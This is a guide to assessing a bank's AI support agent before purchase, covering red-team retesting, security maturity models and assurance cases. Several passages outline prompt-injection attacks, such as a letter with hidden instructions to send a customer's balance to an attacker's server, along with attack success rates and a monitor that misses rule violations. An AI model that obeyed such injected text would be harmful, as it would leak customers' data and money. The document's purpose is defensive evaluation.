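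Pinning the model may not pin the rest of the system. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. When Fable's safeguards block a cybersecurity request, Anthropic has an older model, Opus 4.8, answer instead (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). If the bank's agent ran on a service like that, some messages would reach a model the testers might never have attacked, so they should test the fallback too.

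Tools on other companies' servers are the hardest part to check. Between July and October 2026, the security company Ox Security examined more than 540,000 software components, including MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to AI agents through a shared standard. It found that 67% of the suspicious MCP servers ran on the publisher's own machines, where nobody else could verify the code. It also found that 82% of the suspicious components were malicious from the first version it saw (Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*). Pinning would not have helped with those components, which had no clean version to pin. The safest choice for the bank is to allow no outside tools, and its agent has no obvious need for any.

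Without special hardware, the bank can still get a useful, inexpensive check. On the day of the test, the vendor hashes the standing instructions, tool permissions, filter settings, library list and model identifier into a single string, and the testers print it in their report. The agent then logs the current string with every conversation, and each morning the bank compares the logged strings with the one in the report. A dishonest vendor could fake the string, but the check is meant to catch a much more common problem, which is an honest vendor changing something and forgetting to mention it.

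### Changes that void a test

The table gives a judgement about which earlier results the bank should discard after a change to its agent.

| What changed | Results to discard |
|---|---|
| The model, including a newer version of the same one | All red-team results |
| The standing instructions | All red-team results |
| A filter, a safeguard or the thinking setting | All red-team results |
| A new tool, or more power for an old one, such as a £500 refund limit | Results for every goal the tool could serve, and the estimate of the largest loss |
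| A new source of text, such as PDFs that customers upload | Results on hidden instructions |
| The agent's permissions in the records database | Results on records, from both the red team and the penetration test |
| A software library | Penetration-test results for the parts that use it |
| The logo or colours of the chat window | None |

The bank should test upgrades too. Newer models are usually harder to trick, but Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that OpenAI found resistance to jailbreaks had fallen in some respects in GPT-6.2 and adjusted the model's refusals in response.

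The effects of settings are no easier to predict. With safeguards on, Opus 4.8's browser agent did slightly better with thinking off. In the Gray Swan study, the Chinese model Kimi K2 did better with thinking on, when 30% of a set of proven attacks succeeded, compared with 35% with thinking off.

A full red-team exercise after every edit would cost too much and might lead the vendor to stop improving the agent. For a small change to the instructions, the vendor can replay saved attacks overnight, along with a few hundred new ones from an automated tool. This catches big mistakes but can miss smaller ones. If the edit raised the attack success rate from almost zero to 1%, 300 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. If it raised the rate to only 0.2%, that chance would be 45%, and an attacker with 100 tries would still have an 18% chance of succeeding.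 When the model changes or the agent gets a new tool, the bank should bring the human testers back.

The vendor should install urgent security fixes at once, because waiting for a test could leave a known vulnerability unfixed, and should tell the bank the same day. If a fix changes the model, the instructions or the tools, the bank can switch off refunds and record lookups until the repeat test is done, and let the agent keep answering questions from the help pages.

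Test results also become outdated even if the agent hasn't changed, because attackers keep learning. Dziemian and colleagues plan to rerun their competition every quarter for this reason, and AIUC-1 requires red-teaming at the same interval. Retesting every three months is sensible for an agent that can move money and read customer records. An agent that only recites opening hours could go a year between tests.

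## Measure the security programme with a maturity model

Quarterly retests only help if somebody at the bank arranges them, reads the results and gets the problems fixed. Whether the bank can keep doing this depends on its security programme, meaning the people, rules and tools that protect all its systems. The bank can rate that programme with a maturity model. (Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels look similar, but they grade an audit, not an organisation.)

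### How the AISMM works

The Cloud Security Alliance's AISMM has twelve categories in three domains. The last column holds invented scores for the bank.

| Domain | Category | What it covers in the bank's case | Bank's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Governance | Who may approve an agent that issues refunds | 3 |
| Foundational | Organisation management | Technical rules that stop staff from setting up unapproved AI services | 3 |
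| Foundational | Identity and access management | What the agent's own account can read and do | 1 |
| Foundational | Security monitoring | Logs of lookups and refunds, and alerts when something looks wrong | 3 |
| Structural | Infrastructure | Servers and networks that run AI | 3 |
| Structural | Model security | Which models the bank has approved, and in which versions | 3 |
| Structural | Application security | Standing instructions, filters, tool limits and human approval | 3 |
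| Structural | Data security | Which records and documents the agent can retrieve | 3 |
| Procedural | Risk and provider assessment | Reviews of the vendor and the model company | 3 |
| Procedural | Development and supply chain | Coding assistants, and the libraries inside AI systems | 3 |
| Procedural | Privacy, compliance and audit | Evidence for regulators, and completed questionnaires | 5 |
| Procedural | Incident response | The plan for a hijacked agent | 3 |

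The five levels are Initial, Repeatable, Defined, Capable and Efficient. At Level 1 an organisation has no capabilities specific to AI, so there is nothing to measure. From Level 2 upward, each category has one to three indicators per level, which makes between 48 and 144 across all categories. The AICM has more objectives because the Alliance wrote it to be comprehensive, while the AISMM's indicators are samples of what each level looks like.

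Each indicator has a code, such as MOD-03.1 for the first Level 3 indicator in model security, a short statement that an organisation can check itself against, and a label for the kinds of deployment it applies to. The three kinds are running a model on the organisation's own machines, using one through a cloud company's managed service, and getting one directly from the model's provider or inside a finished product. The support agent is a finished product, so the bank can skip the indicators that apply only to the first two kinds.

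A companion document explains why an organisation that meets an indicator probably has the rest of that level's abilities too, and lists the evidence an assessor should look at, such as logs, settings or training records. The explanation is useful because the Alliance lets organisations replace an indicator with another that represents the same level equally well. Substitution makes sense for a bank improving its own programme, but two companies at Level 3 may have met different indicators, so anyone comparing their scores should ask which ones they replaced.

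When the model came out, its categories and levels had been through public review and drawn more than 600 comments, but its indicators had not yet been publicly reviewed (Mogull, 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)*). The Alliance expects to revise the indicators, so the bank should record which version it used.

### Indicators that nobody should aim for

Some indicators describe practices that the AICM would never recommend, because a control catalogue describes the safeguards an organisation ought to end up with and leaves out the stages in between. The Alliance gives a Level 2 example, "manual reconciliation across three sources". At the bank, this might mean that an analyst compares purchase records, cloud bills and network logs by hand every quarter to find out which AI services staff are using. A new service could run for months before the analyst noticed it. Still,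 a company that does this regularly is ahead of one that has never checked, and behind one whose software checks continuously. The indicator helps an assessor tell these companies apart.

The bank therefore shouldn't treat the indicators as a to-do list. If it starts the quarterly comparison only because the AISMM mentions it, it will meet the indicator without gaining the wider habits that usually accompany that indicator.

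The Alliance advises organisations not to aim for Level 5 in every category, and says most shouldn't aim for it in most categories. Level 5 is expensive, the step up from Level 4 is often steep, and for many uses the extra reduction in risk doesn't justify the cost. For many enterprises, the Alliance suggests Level 3 to 4 in the foundational and structural categories, with higher targets in the few areas that matter most to them. A small organisation might reasonably start by aiming for Level 2 to 3.

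Even a perfect score would not answer the bank's top question, because the AISMM "does not answer: is this particular AI project secure?" A bank at Level 4 in every category could still approve an agent with a badly configured refund tool, while a bank at Level 2 might have been careful with the same agent.

### Why the bank's average is misleading

The bank's twelve levels average (10 × 3 + 5 + 1) / 12 = 3.0. On a board slide, that looks like a respectable programme within the range the Alliance suggests.

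But Level 1 in identity and access management means the bank has no AI-specific control over what the agent's account can do. Suppose the project team connected the agent through an account designed for call-centre staff, which can open any customer's record. One successful prompt injection could then expose every customer's record, and Level 5 in compliance would mostly help the bank report the breach afterwards.

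An average lets strength in one category offset weakness in another, even though an attacker can still exploit the weakness. The wrong repairs can also raise the average as much as the right ones. Raising identity management from Level 1 to Level 4 would lift the bank's average to 3.25, but so would raising infrastructure, governance and supply chain by one level each, which would do much less about the shared account.

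Averaging maturity levels is also doubtful, because the levels are ordinal. They rank programmes without measuring the distance between them. Level 2 is better than Level 1 and Level 3 is better than Level 2, but the two improvements need not be the same size. Any other rising set of numbers would preserve the order as well as 1 to 5 does, and the choice of numbers can change which of two programmes has the higher average.

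| Numbers assigned to Levels 1 to 5 | The bank | A rival at Level 3 in eleven categories and Level 2 in identity | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.00 | 2.92 | The bank |
| 0, 40, 70, 90, 100 | 66.7 | 67.5 | The rival |

The second set of numbers is also invented, but it assumes that the early steps reduce risk the most, which fits the Alliance's remark about Level 5.

A median depends only on order, so it avoids this problem, but the bank's median is also 3 and hides the same weakness. Showing all twelve levels beside their targets is better. If the bank sets a target of Level 4 for identity, monitoring, application security and data security, and Level 3 for everything else, it can report that four categories are below target and that identity is at the bottom of the scale. A board that wants a single number to track each year could use the number of categories below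 target and name the lowest category beside it.

Combining scores from different parts of an organisation causes a similar problem. The Alliance expects a team that runs AI agents to be at a different level from a department that has just switched on an office assistant, so a bank rated Level 3 overall could have a support-agent project at Level 1. The Audit Office of New South Wales, Australia, warns in *Cyber security insights 2025* (2025) that aggregate reporting by state government agencies makes it harder to see how well each one complies.

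### How other models combine scores

The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, published its own AI security maturity model eight days before the Alliance did. Cochran's (2026) *SANS AI Security Maturity Model™ eBook* scores an organisation on three pillars. Protect covers securing AI systems, Utilize covers using AI to defend the organisation, and Govern covers policy and oversight. By default, Protect and Govern each count for 35% of the score and Utilize for 30%. The Alliance's AISMM deliberately doesn't measure how well a security team uses AI, so a bank with good threat-detection software could score better on the SANS model without making its support agent any safer.

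SANS uses two rules to stop a high score on one pillar from making up for a low score on another. An organisation's overall stage can't be more than one above its Govern stage or its lowest pillar. With scores of 5 for Protect, 5 for Utilize and 2 for Govern, the weighted average would be 3.95, but the rules would limit the organisation to Stage 3.

These rules wouldn't catch the bank's problem. SANS Institute's *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026) is a 15-question version of the assessment, and one of its five Protect questions is whether each agent has its own credentials with limited access. Suppose the bank scores 1 on that question, 4 on the other four Protect questions, and 3 on both other pillars. If a pillar's score is the average of its answers, Protect scores 3.4 and the overall score is 3.14. No pillar is low enough to trigger a limit.

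SANS's most useful rule is that an organisation should score itself no higher than 2 on a question if it can describe what it does but can't point to a document, policy or metric. The rule is right for any score that the bank will show to somebody else, because an outsider can't tell whether an undocumented safeguard works. But SANS Institute (2026) goes too far in claiming that a 30-person company with a genuine Stage 2 has stronger security than an enterprise that claims Stage 3 without documents, since a safeguard can work without paperwork.

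OWASP, a non-profit community that writes software security guidance, released its AI Maturity Assessment in August 2025, according to Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* (2026). Tripwire describes it as an adaptation of an older OWASP model for ordinary software, with eight domains that cover the life of an AI system. The domains include privacy and responsible AI as well as design, testing and operations, and Cyber Compliance Watch says each has three levels. The assessment would suit a bank that wanted to look at fairness and security together, but a good overall result could come largely from the fairness work. In the older model, assessors average the activity scores within each practice and then add up the practice scores (OWASP SAMM's *Step 2*), so the total has the same weakness as the bank's 3.0.

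In June 2026, OWASP added a second model, for the adoption of AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports that OWASP presents it as a practical decision tool for organisations that have adopted agents faster than they have developed governance for them.

| Model | What it rates | Scale | How the scores combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISMM | The security programme that protects a company's use of AI | Five levels in 12 categories | Each category has its own level |
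| SANS | The same, plus the security team's use of AI | Five stages in three pillars | Weighted average with two limits |
| OWASP AI Maturity Assessment | An organisation's AI work, including privacy and fairness | Three levels in eight domains | Its parent model averages and adds |
| Kim and colleagues' matrix | One AI system | Four grades in 41 subcategories | The worst grade limits the result |

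SANS also uses the initials AISMM, for example in the download link in Cochran's *AI Security Maturity Model™ eBook* (2026). If a vendor says it is at "AISMM Level 3", the bank has to ask which AISMM it means, and should then ask for the 12 levels or the 15 answers behind the number.

### A maturity matrix for one system

Kim and colleagues assess the maturity of a single AI system, which is closer to what the bank is buying. An assessor interviews the people who commissioned, designed, built, installed and use the system, as well as people it affects, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then grades 41 subcategories, from the system's original purpose to its monitoring after launch. Each subcategory gets a process grade and an outcome grade, on a scale of Lagging, Basic, Intermediate and Industry-Leading.

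The assessor bases the overall opinion on the worst grade. If any part of the system is Lagging, the opinion is that the system falls short of baseline industry expectations, the second of four possible opinions. A system with 81 Industry-Leading grades and one Lagging grade would get that opinion despite averaging 3.96 out of 4. The first opinion is for cases where the assessor didn't have enough access to judge. It doesn't measure quality, so averaging the opinions would make even less sense than averaging levels.

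This approach would catch the shared account if an assessor graded it as Lagging. But all 41 subcategories count equally, so an agent that nobody can switch off gets the same overall opinion as one whose team forgot to document its modelling decisions. The bank could use the worst-grade rule but apply it only to the few requirements whose failure would stop the purchase. It would also need to add security requirements, since none of the 41 headings is specifically about security.

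Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees:

- The first was a tool for tagging business documents at a private firm, which had already abandoned it. The researchers interviewed four people who had worked on it.
- The second was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed seven people, including three who would use it.

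The interviews turned up problems that an assessor who looked only at the software would probably have missed. A leader on the document project said the firm had wanted to show that it was "doing something in the AI domain", although there was little evidence that the tool was feasible. A designer said the team had built something nobody was asking for. On the housing project, one user wanted to know how the model's decisions affected people later but had no way to find out.

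The trial tested much less of the outcome side. Kim and colleagues didn't collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they had little basis for grading what the systems did. Members of the research team did the assessing, so the trial can't show whether two independent assessors would give the same system the same grades.

The six experts had extensive experience in AI assurance, auditing or governance, and the researchers found them through professional contacts and referrals. After a presentation of about ten minutes, most thought the framework was sound. Three warned that assessors' skills and judgements could differ enough to cause errors. One thought it fitted general-purpose AI less well, which matters for a support agent that runs on a general-purpose model. Another couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment. Because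 the experts had only just seen the method, their opinions are more useful for finding gaps than for showing that it works.

### Whether a higher level means fewer breaches

The case for these models rests mainly on expert judgement. The Alliance gives a reason for each AISMM indicator. SANS says practitioners validated its model in field assessments and a panel reviewed it. These checks are a good way to find confusing questions, but they don't show that organisations at Stage 4 have fewer breaches than those at Stage 2. Kim and colleagues say a true test of their matrix would require randomly assigning organisations to use it or not, fixing the problems it found, and following the systems over several years.

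Such tests are uncommon. Kim and colleagues cite a review that found about two-thirds of responsible AI tools lacked even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

Marsh McLennan's insurance study is the closest evidence, and it supports using particular questions more than overall levels. A level that combined the study's strongest question, on enforcing secure settings, with its weak question on multi-factor authentication for administrators would predict claims less accurately than the first question alone. The AISMM is less than seven months old, so there has been little time to compare its scores with incidents.

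The bank can start collecting its own evidence. Each time the agent has an incident or fails a red-team exercise, the bank can record which of the twelve categories the failure belonged to and that category's level at the time. If failures keep occurring in categories at Level 4, the scores are probably too generous.

### When somebody checks the scores

Australian government auditors have compared self-assessed maturity with evidence several times, with discouraging results. New South Wales requires its agencies to rate themselves on 20 security requirements and on the Essential Eight, a national list of basic safeguards. The state's auditor checked these ratings at nine agencies (Audit Office of NSW's *Compliance with the NSW Cyber Security Policy*). All nine had overstated their maturity on at least one of the 20 requirements, and seven couldn't support their Essential Eight ratings with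 evidence (iTnews' *NSW gov cyber security progress "insufficient", audit finds*). Seven had also signed the standard statement of compliance without adapting the template's wording to their own situation.

At the federal level, five of 18 government bodies said they had reached the required "managing" level, but only one had appropriate evidence (iTnews' *Fed govt cyber resilience unchanged since last year*). In the following year's audit, two of 19 claimed the level and both could prove it (iTnews' *Cyber basics still beyond fed gov as Essential Eight mandate looms*). The earlier audit may have made people more careful, but the numbers are too small to be sure, and the auditor may have looked at different bodies. A missing document doesn't prove that a safeguard was missing, but nine out of nine is hard to explain by misfiled documents. The federal government has since planned a pilot to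 verify self-assessments because of what an official report calls "optimism bias" (IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift*).

The US Department of Defense has a larger programme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Unlike the AISMM's levels, its three levels depend on how sensitive a contractor's information is, so a Level 1 contractor may have an excellent security programme and handle less sensitive data. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists 15 requirements for Level 1 and 110 for Level 2, with another 24 added at Level 3.

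Contractors that handle more sensitive information also report a score. A contractor that meets all 110 requirements scores 110. Others lose points for each requirement they haven't implemented, usually with no credit for partial work, according to DIBCAC (2020), the department's assessment centre. The score can fall as low as −203. MeriTalk reports that the average was −25 in 2022 and −12 in 2024, so many contractors were willing to admit serious gaps.

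The average then jumped to +33 in 2025 and +51 in 2026. Over the same two years, the share of contractors who were extremely or very confident in their score's accuracy fell from 94% to 89% and then to 65% (Infosecurity Magazine, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, 2026). Only 1% thought they were completely prepared for certification.

These figures come from a survey of 302 contractors for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to contractors and benefits if they feel unprepared. Nobody rescored the companies, so the survey measures their doubts about their scores, not errors in them. The interviews took place in May 2026, when many contractors still expected to need outside assessments from November, which may have made them reread their answers and doubt them more. In July the government suspended the requirement. It wanted to consider the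 burden on small businesses, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026).

Assessments are a burden for the department's contractors, about three-quarters of which are small businesses. The department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. But the DoD Office of Inspector General found contractors that hadn't encrypted their computers' hard drives or disabled inactive accounts, and blamed contracting officers for not verifying compliance.

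When outside assessors measure the programme, someone also has to check that the assessors are qualified. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that the department had no quality checks to ensure that its accreditation body authorised only assessment firms that met all the requirements.

The bank's internal audit team, which didn't build the programme, can use the AISMM's list of evidence to recheck the four categories with a Level 4 target. The bank doesn't need an outside firm to rescore all twelve. For identity management, an auditor could log in with the agent's credentials and try to open a stranger's record. This test takes a few minutes and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the programme.

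## Combine the artifacts into one case and decide

Suppose the bank's auditor logs in with the agent's credentials and opens a stranger's record. The vendor's certificate may still be genuine and its SOC 2 report clean, so the head of security has to weigh a serious failure against documents that are reassuring. An assurance case puts that reasoning in writing so that other people can check it.

### How an assurance case works

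In an assurance case, the argument is the reasoning that connects the top claim, the sub-claims and the evidence, and is the easiest part to leave out. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) splits the link between evidence and claim into two steps. The first step is to state what somebody measured, such as "testers made 300 attempts to get another customer's record, and all of them failed". The second is to state what the measurement means, such as "the model gives away a record in fewer than 1% of attempts". The measurement supports that conclusion only if certain conditions hold, which Bloomfield and Rushby write down as a "sideclaim". Here, the attempts have to be independent, and customers have to get the version that the testers attacked. A vendor that sends only the test result leaves the bank to check those conditions.

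The method comes from safety engineering. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Rail, aviation, medicine and other industries later adopted them, but how well they have worked is harder to judge. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) say in *Safety Cases* that supporters have justified them with theory and plausible common-sense arguments. Maturity models have much the same support.

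Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. The bank faces this risk because a project team that wants its agent approved will tend to write a case that favors approval. The head of security can ask somebody outside the team to challenge the argument before anyone signs the case.

Security adds a difficulty because attackers, unlike accidental faults, deliberately look for the weakest part of a case. Alexander, Hawkins and Kelly (2017) nevertheless thought writing a security case was compatible with the usual ways of evaluating security, and would help with training and preserving an organisation's knowledge.

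Researchers have since applied the method to AI. Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, built two example cases about attacks on language models. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, criticised existing tests as a "patchwork of evidence" that was hard to connect to decisions. In their example, a red team estimates how much effort it takes to get round an AI assistant's safeguards. The developer then estimates risk by modelling how many would-be misusers that effort would deter. The bank can similarly convert an attack success rate into pounds lost per day.

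Feakins and colleagues criticise much of this work for concentrating on release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout development, and that test flights without crashes are only one part of the argument for their safety. This gives the bank a reason to base its case on limits built into its own software and to use the red team's results as support.

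### A top claim that the bank can defend

The bank can't defend the natural top claim, "An outsider cannot cause an unauthorised refund or disclosure," as written. Nobody can rule out prompt injection, and a single £150 refund obtained by tricking the agent would disprove the claim. Barrett and colleagues found that all-or-nothing claims about AI systems are often impossible to support. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act in the physical world, lists what to specify instead, including the versions, the tasks, the system's authority and the acceptable risk.

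A version that the bank could defend is:

> While version 4.2 runs with the settings the bank tested, an outsider cannot use the agent to get another customer's data, and unauthorised refunds cannot total more than £10,000 a day.

The claim can keep the word "cannot" for disclosure because ordinary code can enforce that part. The refund part limits the loss instead, because some attacks will work. "Outsider" means a customer, or anyone else who can put text where the agent will read it. An attacker who logs in with a customer's stolen password would see that customer's data, but the bank should cover that in a separate case about its login page.

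### The completed case

The bank can record how well the evidence supports each sub-claim using three labels from *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Xiaowei Huang, 2026). A sub-claim is "established" if the evidence meets a standard the bank set beforehand, "addressed but not established" if a method in use could check it but the evidence falls short, and "unaddressed" if none could.

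Huang tried the labels on 456 recorded conversations between a phone company's support agent and simulated customers. The agent ran on a model from early 2025, so its failure rates are out of date, but the comparison between checks is still useful. The benchmark's own check looked only at outcomes and marked 231 conversations as failures. Checking every step against the company's written rules, along with two other methods, brought the number with at least one problem to 407. For example, the agent was not allowed to restore a line after reading that its contract had ended. It broke this rule in 30 of the 32 conversations where the situation came up, and the benchmark scored 22 of those 30 as successes.

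Huang then replayed the 30 calls through a gate, which is code that blocks forbidden actions. The gate blocked all 30. If every call passes through it, the gate gives an exact guarantee for that rule, but only for a system that has the gate. The bank's refund limit works the same way.

Here is the bank's case, with invented results.

| | Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining gap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
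| 1 | The agent can open only the logged-in customer's records and letters | The auditor's test with the agent's credentials | The agent uses a call-centre account that opens any record | Not established, because the test refuted it |
| 2 | A reply cannot carry data to anyone else | None | The chat window may display links and images from outside | Unaddressed |
| 3 | Payment software stops refunds at £200 each and £10,000 a day | Test refunds on both sides of each limit | An attacker can take up to £10,000 a day | Established |
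| 4 | The model seldom does what an attacker wants | 300 failed attempts by the bank's red team, and the model's system card | A cleverer attacker may do better | Addressed, not established |
| 5 | Customers get the version that testers attacked | A daily comparison of version strings, and the AI bill of materials | The vendor could fake a string | Established, if the vendor is honest |
| 6 | Staff would notice an attack and stop the agent | Logs, and the vendor's SOC 2 report | No incident occurred, so the auditor couldn't test the shutdown plan | Addressed, not established |
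| 7 | The vendor and the bank will keep all this true | AI-CAIQ answers, certificates, the SOC 2 report and the AISMM levels | The SOC 2 period ended in June, and the refund function arrived in August | Addressed, not established |

Row 2 came from writing out the argument. Even if the restriction in row 1 works perfectly and the agent can open only the logged-in customer's records, an attacker could hide instructions in a letter telling the agent to send the account balance to the attacker's server through a web link. The vendor could get a clean result on all of its documents without any of them mentioning this attack.

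Row 1 has to cover letters as well as records, since the agent can search past correspondence. If the search returns every customer's letters, a customer could read another customer's complaint without having to trick the agent.

The top claim also depends more on some rows than on others. If row 4 fails, row 3 still caps the loss from refunds, but if row 1 fails, only the model's good behaviour protects the records. So the bank should spend its next week on the agent's account and leave the model's attack success rate for later. Reporting the percentage of sub-claims established would hide this difference, as the average maturity score does.

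Each gap needs its own record, or people will forget it after the meeting. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a form for this, with spaces for the claim in doubt, the reason for the doubt, its severity, the reviewer, what would trigger it, the response and the remaining risk. For row 2, the trigger might be any change to the chat window.

### When four documents are one witness

Row 7 looks well supported, with four or more documents behind it. How much they add depends on where their contents came from.

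Suppose the bank starts with a 50% belief in a claim and receives four artifacts, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the artifacts are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely, the bank can multiply the ratios. The odds rise from 1 to 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, and the belief rises to 16/17, or about 94%.

Now suppose that all four documents repeat one engineer's statement that the records service checks the customer's identity. Once the bank has read the first, the other three would look the same whether the statement was true or false, so each of those three has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds stay at 2, so the belief stays at 2/3, or 67%.

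| Independent sources behind the four documents | Combined likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 94% |
| 3 | 8 | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 80% |
| 1 | 2 | 67% |

Most real documents fall between these cases. An auditor who starts from the vendor's own list of controls but also samples the vendor's logs adds some new evidence. If each of the last three documents had a ratio of 1.2 once the bank had read the earlier ones, the combined ratio would be about 3.5 and the bank's belief would be 78%.

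In Huang's experiment, for example, one method was a monitor, a program trained on the benchmark's own pass and fail labels to spot failing conversations. It agreed with the benchmark in 80% of conversations, and both flagged 161 of the same ones, compared with about 93 expected by chance. But the monitor caught none of the 30 forbidden line restorations, because its labels concerned outcomes and didn't identify that rule violation. Huang calls two sources that share labels "one witness, not two", though an assessor might have taken their agreement as confirmation.

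The bank can trace its own documents in the same way:

| Document | Where its contents start | What somebody else adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI-CAIQ answers | The vendor's staff and policies, perhaps through a drafting tool | Nothing |
| Level 1 registry entry | The same answers | Nothing |
| Valid-AI-ted badge | The same answers | A language model's opinion of the wording |
| SOC 2 report | The vendor's description of its system and list of controls | The auditor's tests, mostly on the vendor's records |
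| ISO certificate | The vendor's risk assessment and policies | The auditor's interviews and samples |
| AI bill of materials | The vendor's build software | Nothing, until somebody compares it with the running system |
| Model's system card | The model company's tests | Sometimes an outside tester's results |
| Vendor's red-team report | Testers the vendor hired, with a scope it agreed | The attacks |
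| Bank's red-team report | The bank's testers | Nothing from the vendor, except perhaps the test environment |

The first three rows count as one source. The next two both rely on the vendor's records, and they overlap further if one firm did both audits and reused its interviews. If DeepDelver's allegations are true, a Delve client could have had a SOC 2 report, an ISO certificate and a set of questionnaire answers that all came from one company's templates.

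Test reports can overlap too, even when different firms wrote them. If the vendor's testers and the bank's testers used the same public list of attacks, they would both miss an attack that isn't on it.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, two pieces of evidence that each give 49% confidence in a claim give 74% together if they are independent, 49% if one covers nothing beyond what the other covers, and 98% if they don't overlap at all. An assessor who claims independence therefore needs evidence for it. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence and an analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two are independent, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, so together they give 99.5%. If the assessor is only 90% confident that the methods are independent enough, they multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%.

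That last step seems too harsh, since 89.5% is lower than the 95% from testing alone. Even if the two methods overlap completely, the bank still has the test. Allowing for that gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. Dependence matters more when each document is weak by itself, as most of those behind row 7 are.

A second line of evidence can greatly increase confidence in a system. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a safety system that had passed both operational testing and a formal check against its specification. In one plausible example, adding the second kind of evidence cut the doubt to a third of its previous level. But they also found cases in which entirely favourable new evidence lowered confidence. This can happen when a result looks too good. If an automated tool finds no successful attacks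 on the bank's agent, and none on an old model that everybody knows how to trick, the bank should suspect the tool and doubt earlier results that relied on it. Littlewood and Wright don't say how often such reversals happen with real experts and real systems.

There is no settled way to quantify confidence in a whole case. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes a method, but leaves a systematic treatment of dependence for later work. The bank can do well enough by counting sources instead of documents. It can also get evidence that the vendor hasn't handled. The NCSC's *Vendor Security Assessment*, which advises network operators, recommends spot checks and evidence taken from the product itself. The auditor made this kind of check by logging in with the agent's credentials, and the bank learned more from it than from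 everything in row 7.

### The decision and its conditions

The bank shouldn't approve the agent as it stands, because row 1 is false and nobody has examined row 2. Refusing it outright would be excessive, though, since the agent could answer general questions without touching anything valuable. The head of security could approve it in stages:

- **Now:** the agent answers questions from the public help pages. It has no access to records, letters or refunds.
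- **Records and letters:** the bank gives the agent its own account, and the records service takes the customer's identity from the login. The chat window blocks outside links and images. Testers then try to get round both measures, and the bank turns on lookups if they fail.
- **Refunds:** staff rehearse switching the agent off, at night as well as in office hours. The bank turns on refunds when they can do it within a few minutes.
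- **Afterwards:** the approval lapses after three months unless the bank has retested the agent. If the version string changes without notice, the bank's software turns off lookups and refunds until somebody has found out why. One confirmed leak also turns off lookups.

These conditions are close to those in EFR's *Security risk in agentic artificial intelligence for finance* (2026), a European finance-industry paper that calls for agents to have as little access as possible, human approval for high-impact actions, "circuit breakers" that cut an agent off automatically, and periodic reassessment. The automatic cut-off matters because a written argument can't stop an agent. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) likewise distinguishes assurance cases, which organise evidence, from enforcement software, which acts while the system runs.

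The bank still accepts some risk. With one £200 attempt a minute and a 1% success rate, it would lose about £2,880 a day, well under the ceiling. The ceiling takes effect only if the success rate exceeds about 3.5%, so it mainly protects the bank in case its red team was wrong. Over a weekend it would limit the loss to £20,000 even if every attempt succeeded.

Someone has to own each remaining risk. When evidence only partly supports a claim, the assessment method in the NCSC's *Making principles based assurance a reality* reports the shortfall as a risk for the product's users to manage. At the bank, a named manager should accept the £10,000 a day and the uncertainty in row 4, and be able to reverse the decision without calling a meeting.

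The case also needs updating. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and people who manage the changes. An agent can break all three assumptions, particularly if AI tools also write and summarise the evidence. The bank can keep the table beside the list of changes that void a test, and reopen the affected rows whenever one of them happens.

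### The argument for a single document

The bank has now read at least nine documents to decide on one supplier. Most buyers will not read that many, which is the best reason to want a single document that answers every question.

Separate assessments duplicate a lot of work. In ProcessUnity's survey, most organisations spent more than 40 hours on one supplier assessment. If 200 customers of the same vendor each spend 40 hours, they use 8,000 hours in total, more than four people's work for a year. Much of that time goes on asking the same questions, which the vendor answers 200 times. A shared document would let both sides do this work once.

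It would also make vendors easier to compare, as a shared catalogue does, and stop them from sending only the document that makes them look best. Small buyers would gain the most, because a bakery that wants a chatbot to take cake orders has no head of security and would realistically read either one label or nothing.

Schemes such as STAR Level 2 already go some way towards this by putting several assessments under one badge.

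Combining the parts into one case doesn't remove the differences between them. The first difference is what they assess. Some documents assess a company and others a product, while rows 1 and 3 of the bank's case are about the bank's own software, which no outside scheme could have assessed in advance. The NCSC accepts this division in its own work. Its CRT scheme doesn't try to judge how well a product does its job, and the NCSC tells buyers to use other assurance services for that.

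The artifacts also come from different parties. The vendor has to say what it intends, an auditor has to be free to contradict the vendor, and only the bank can say what loss it will accept. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that responsibility for an agent's security is shared. No one company therefore has all the evidence.

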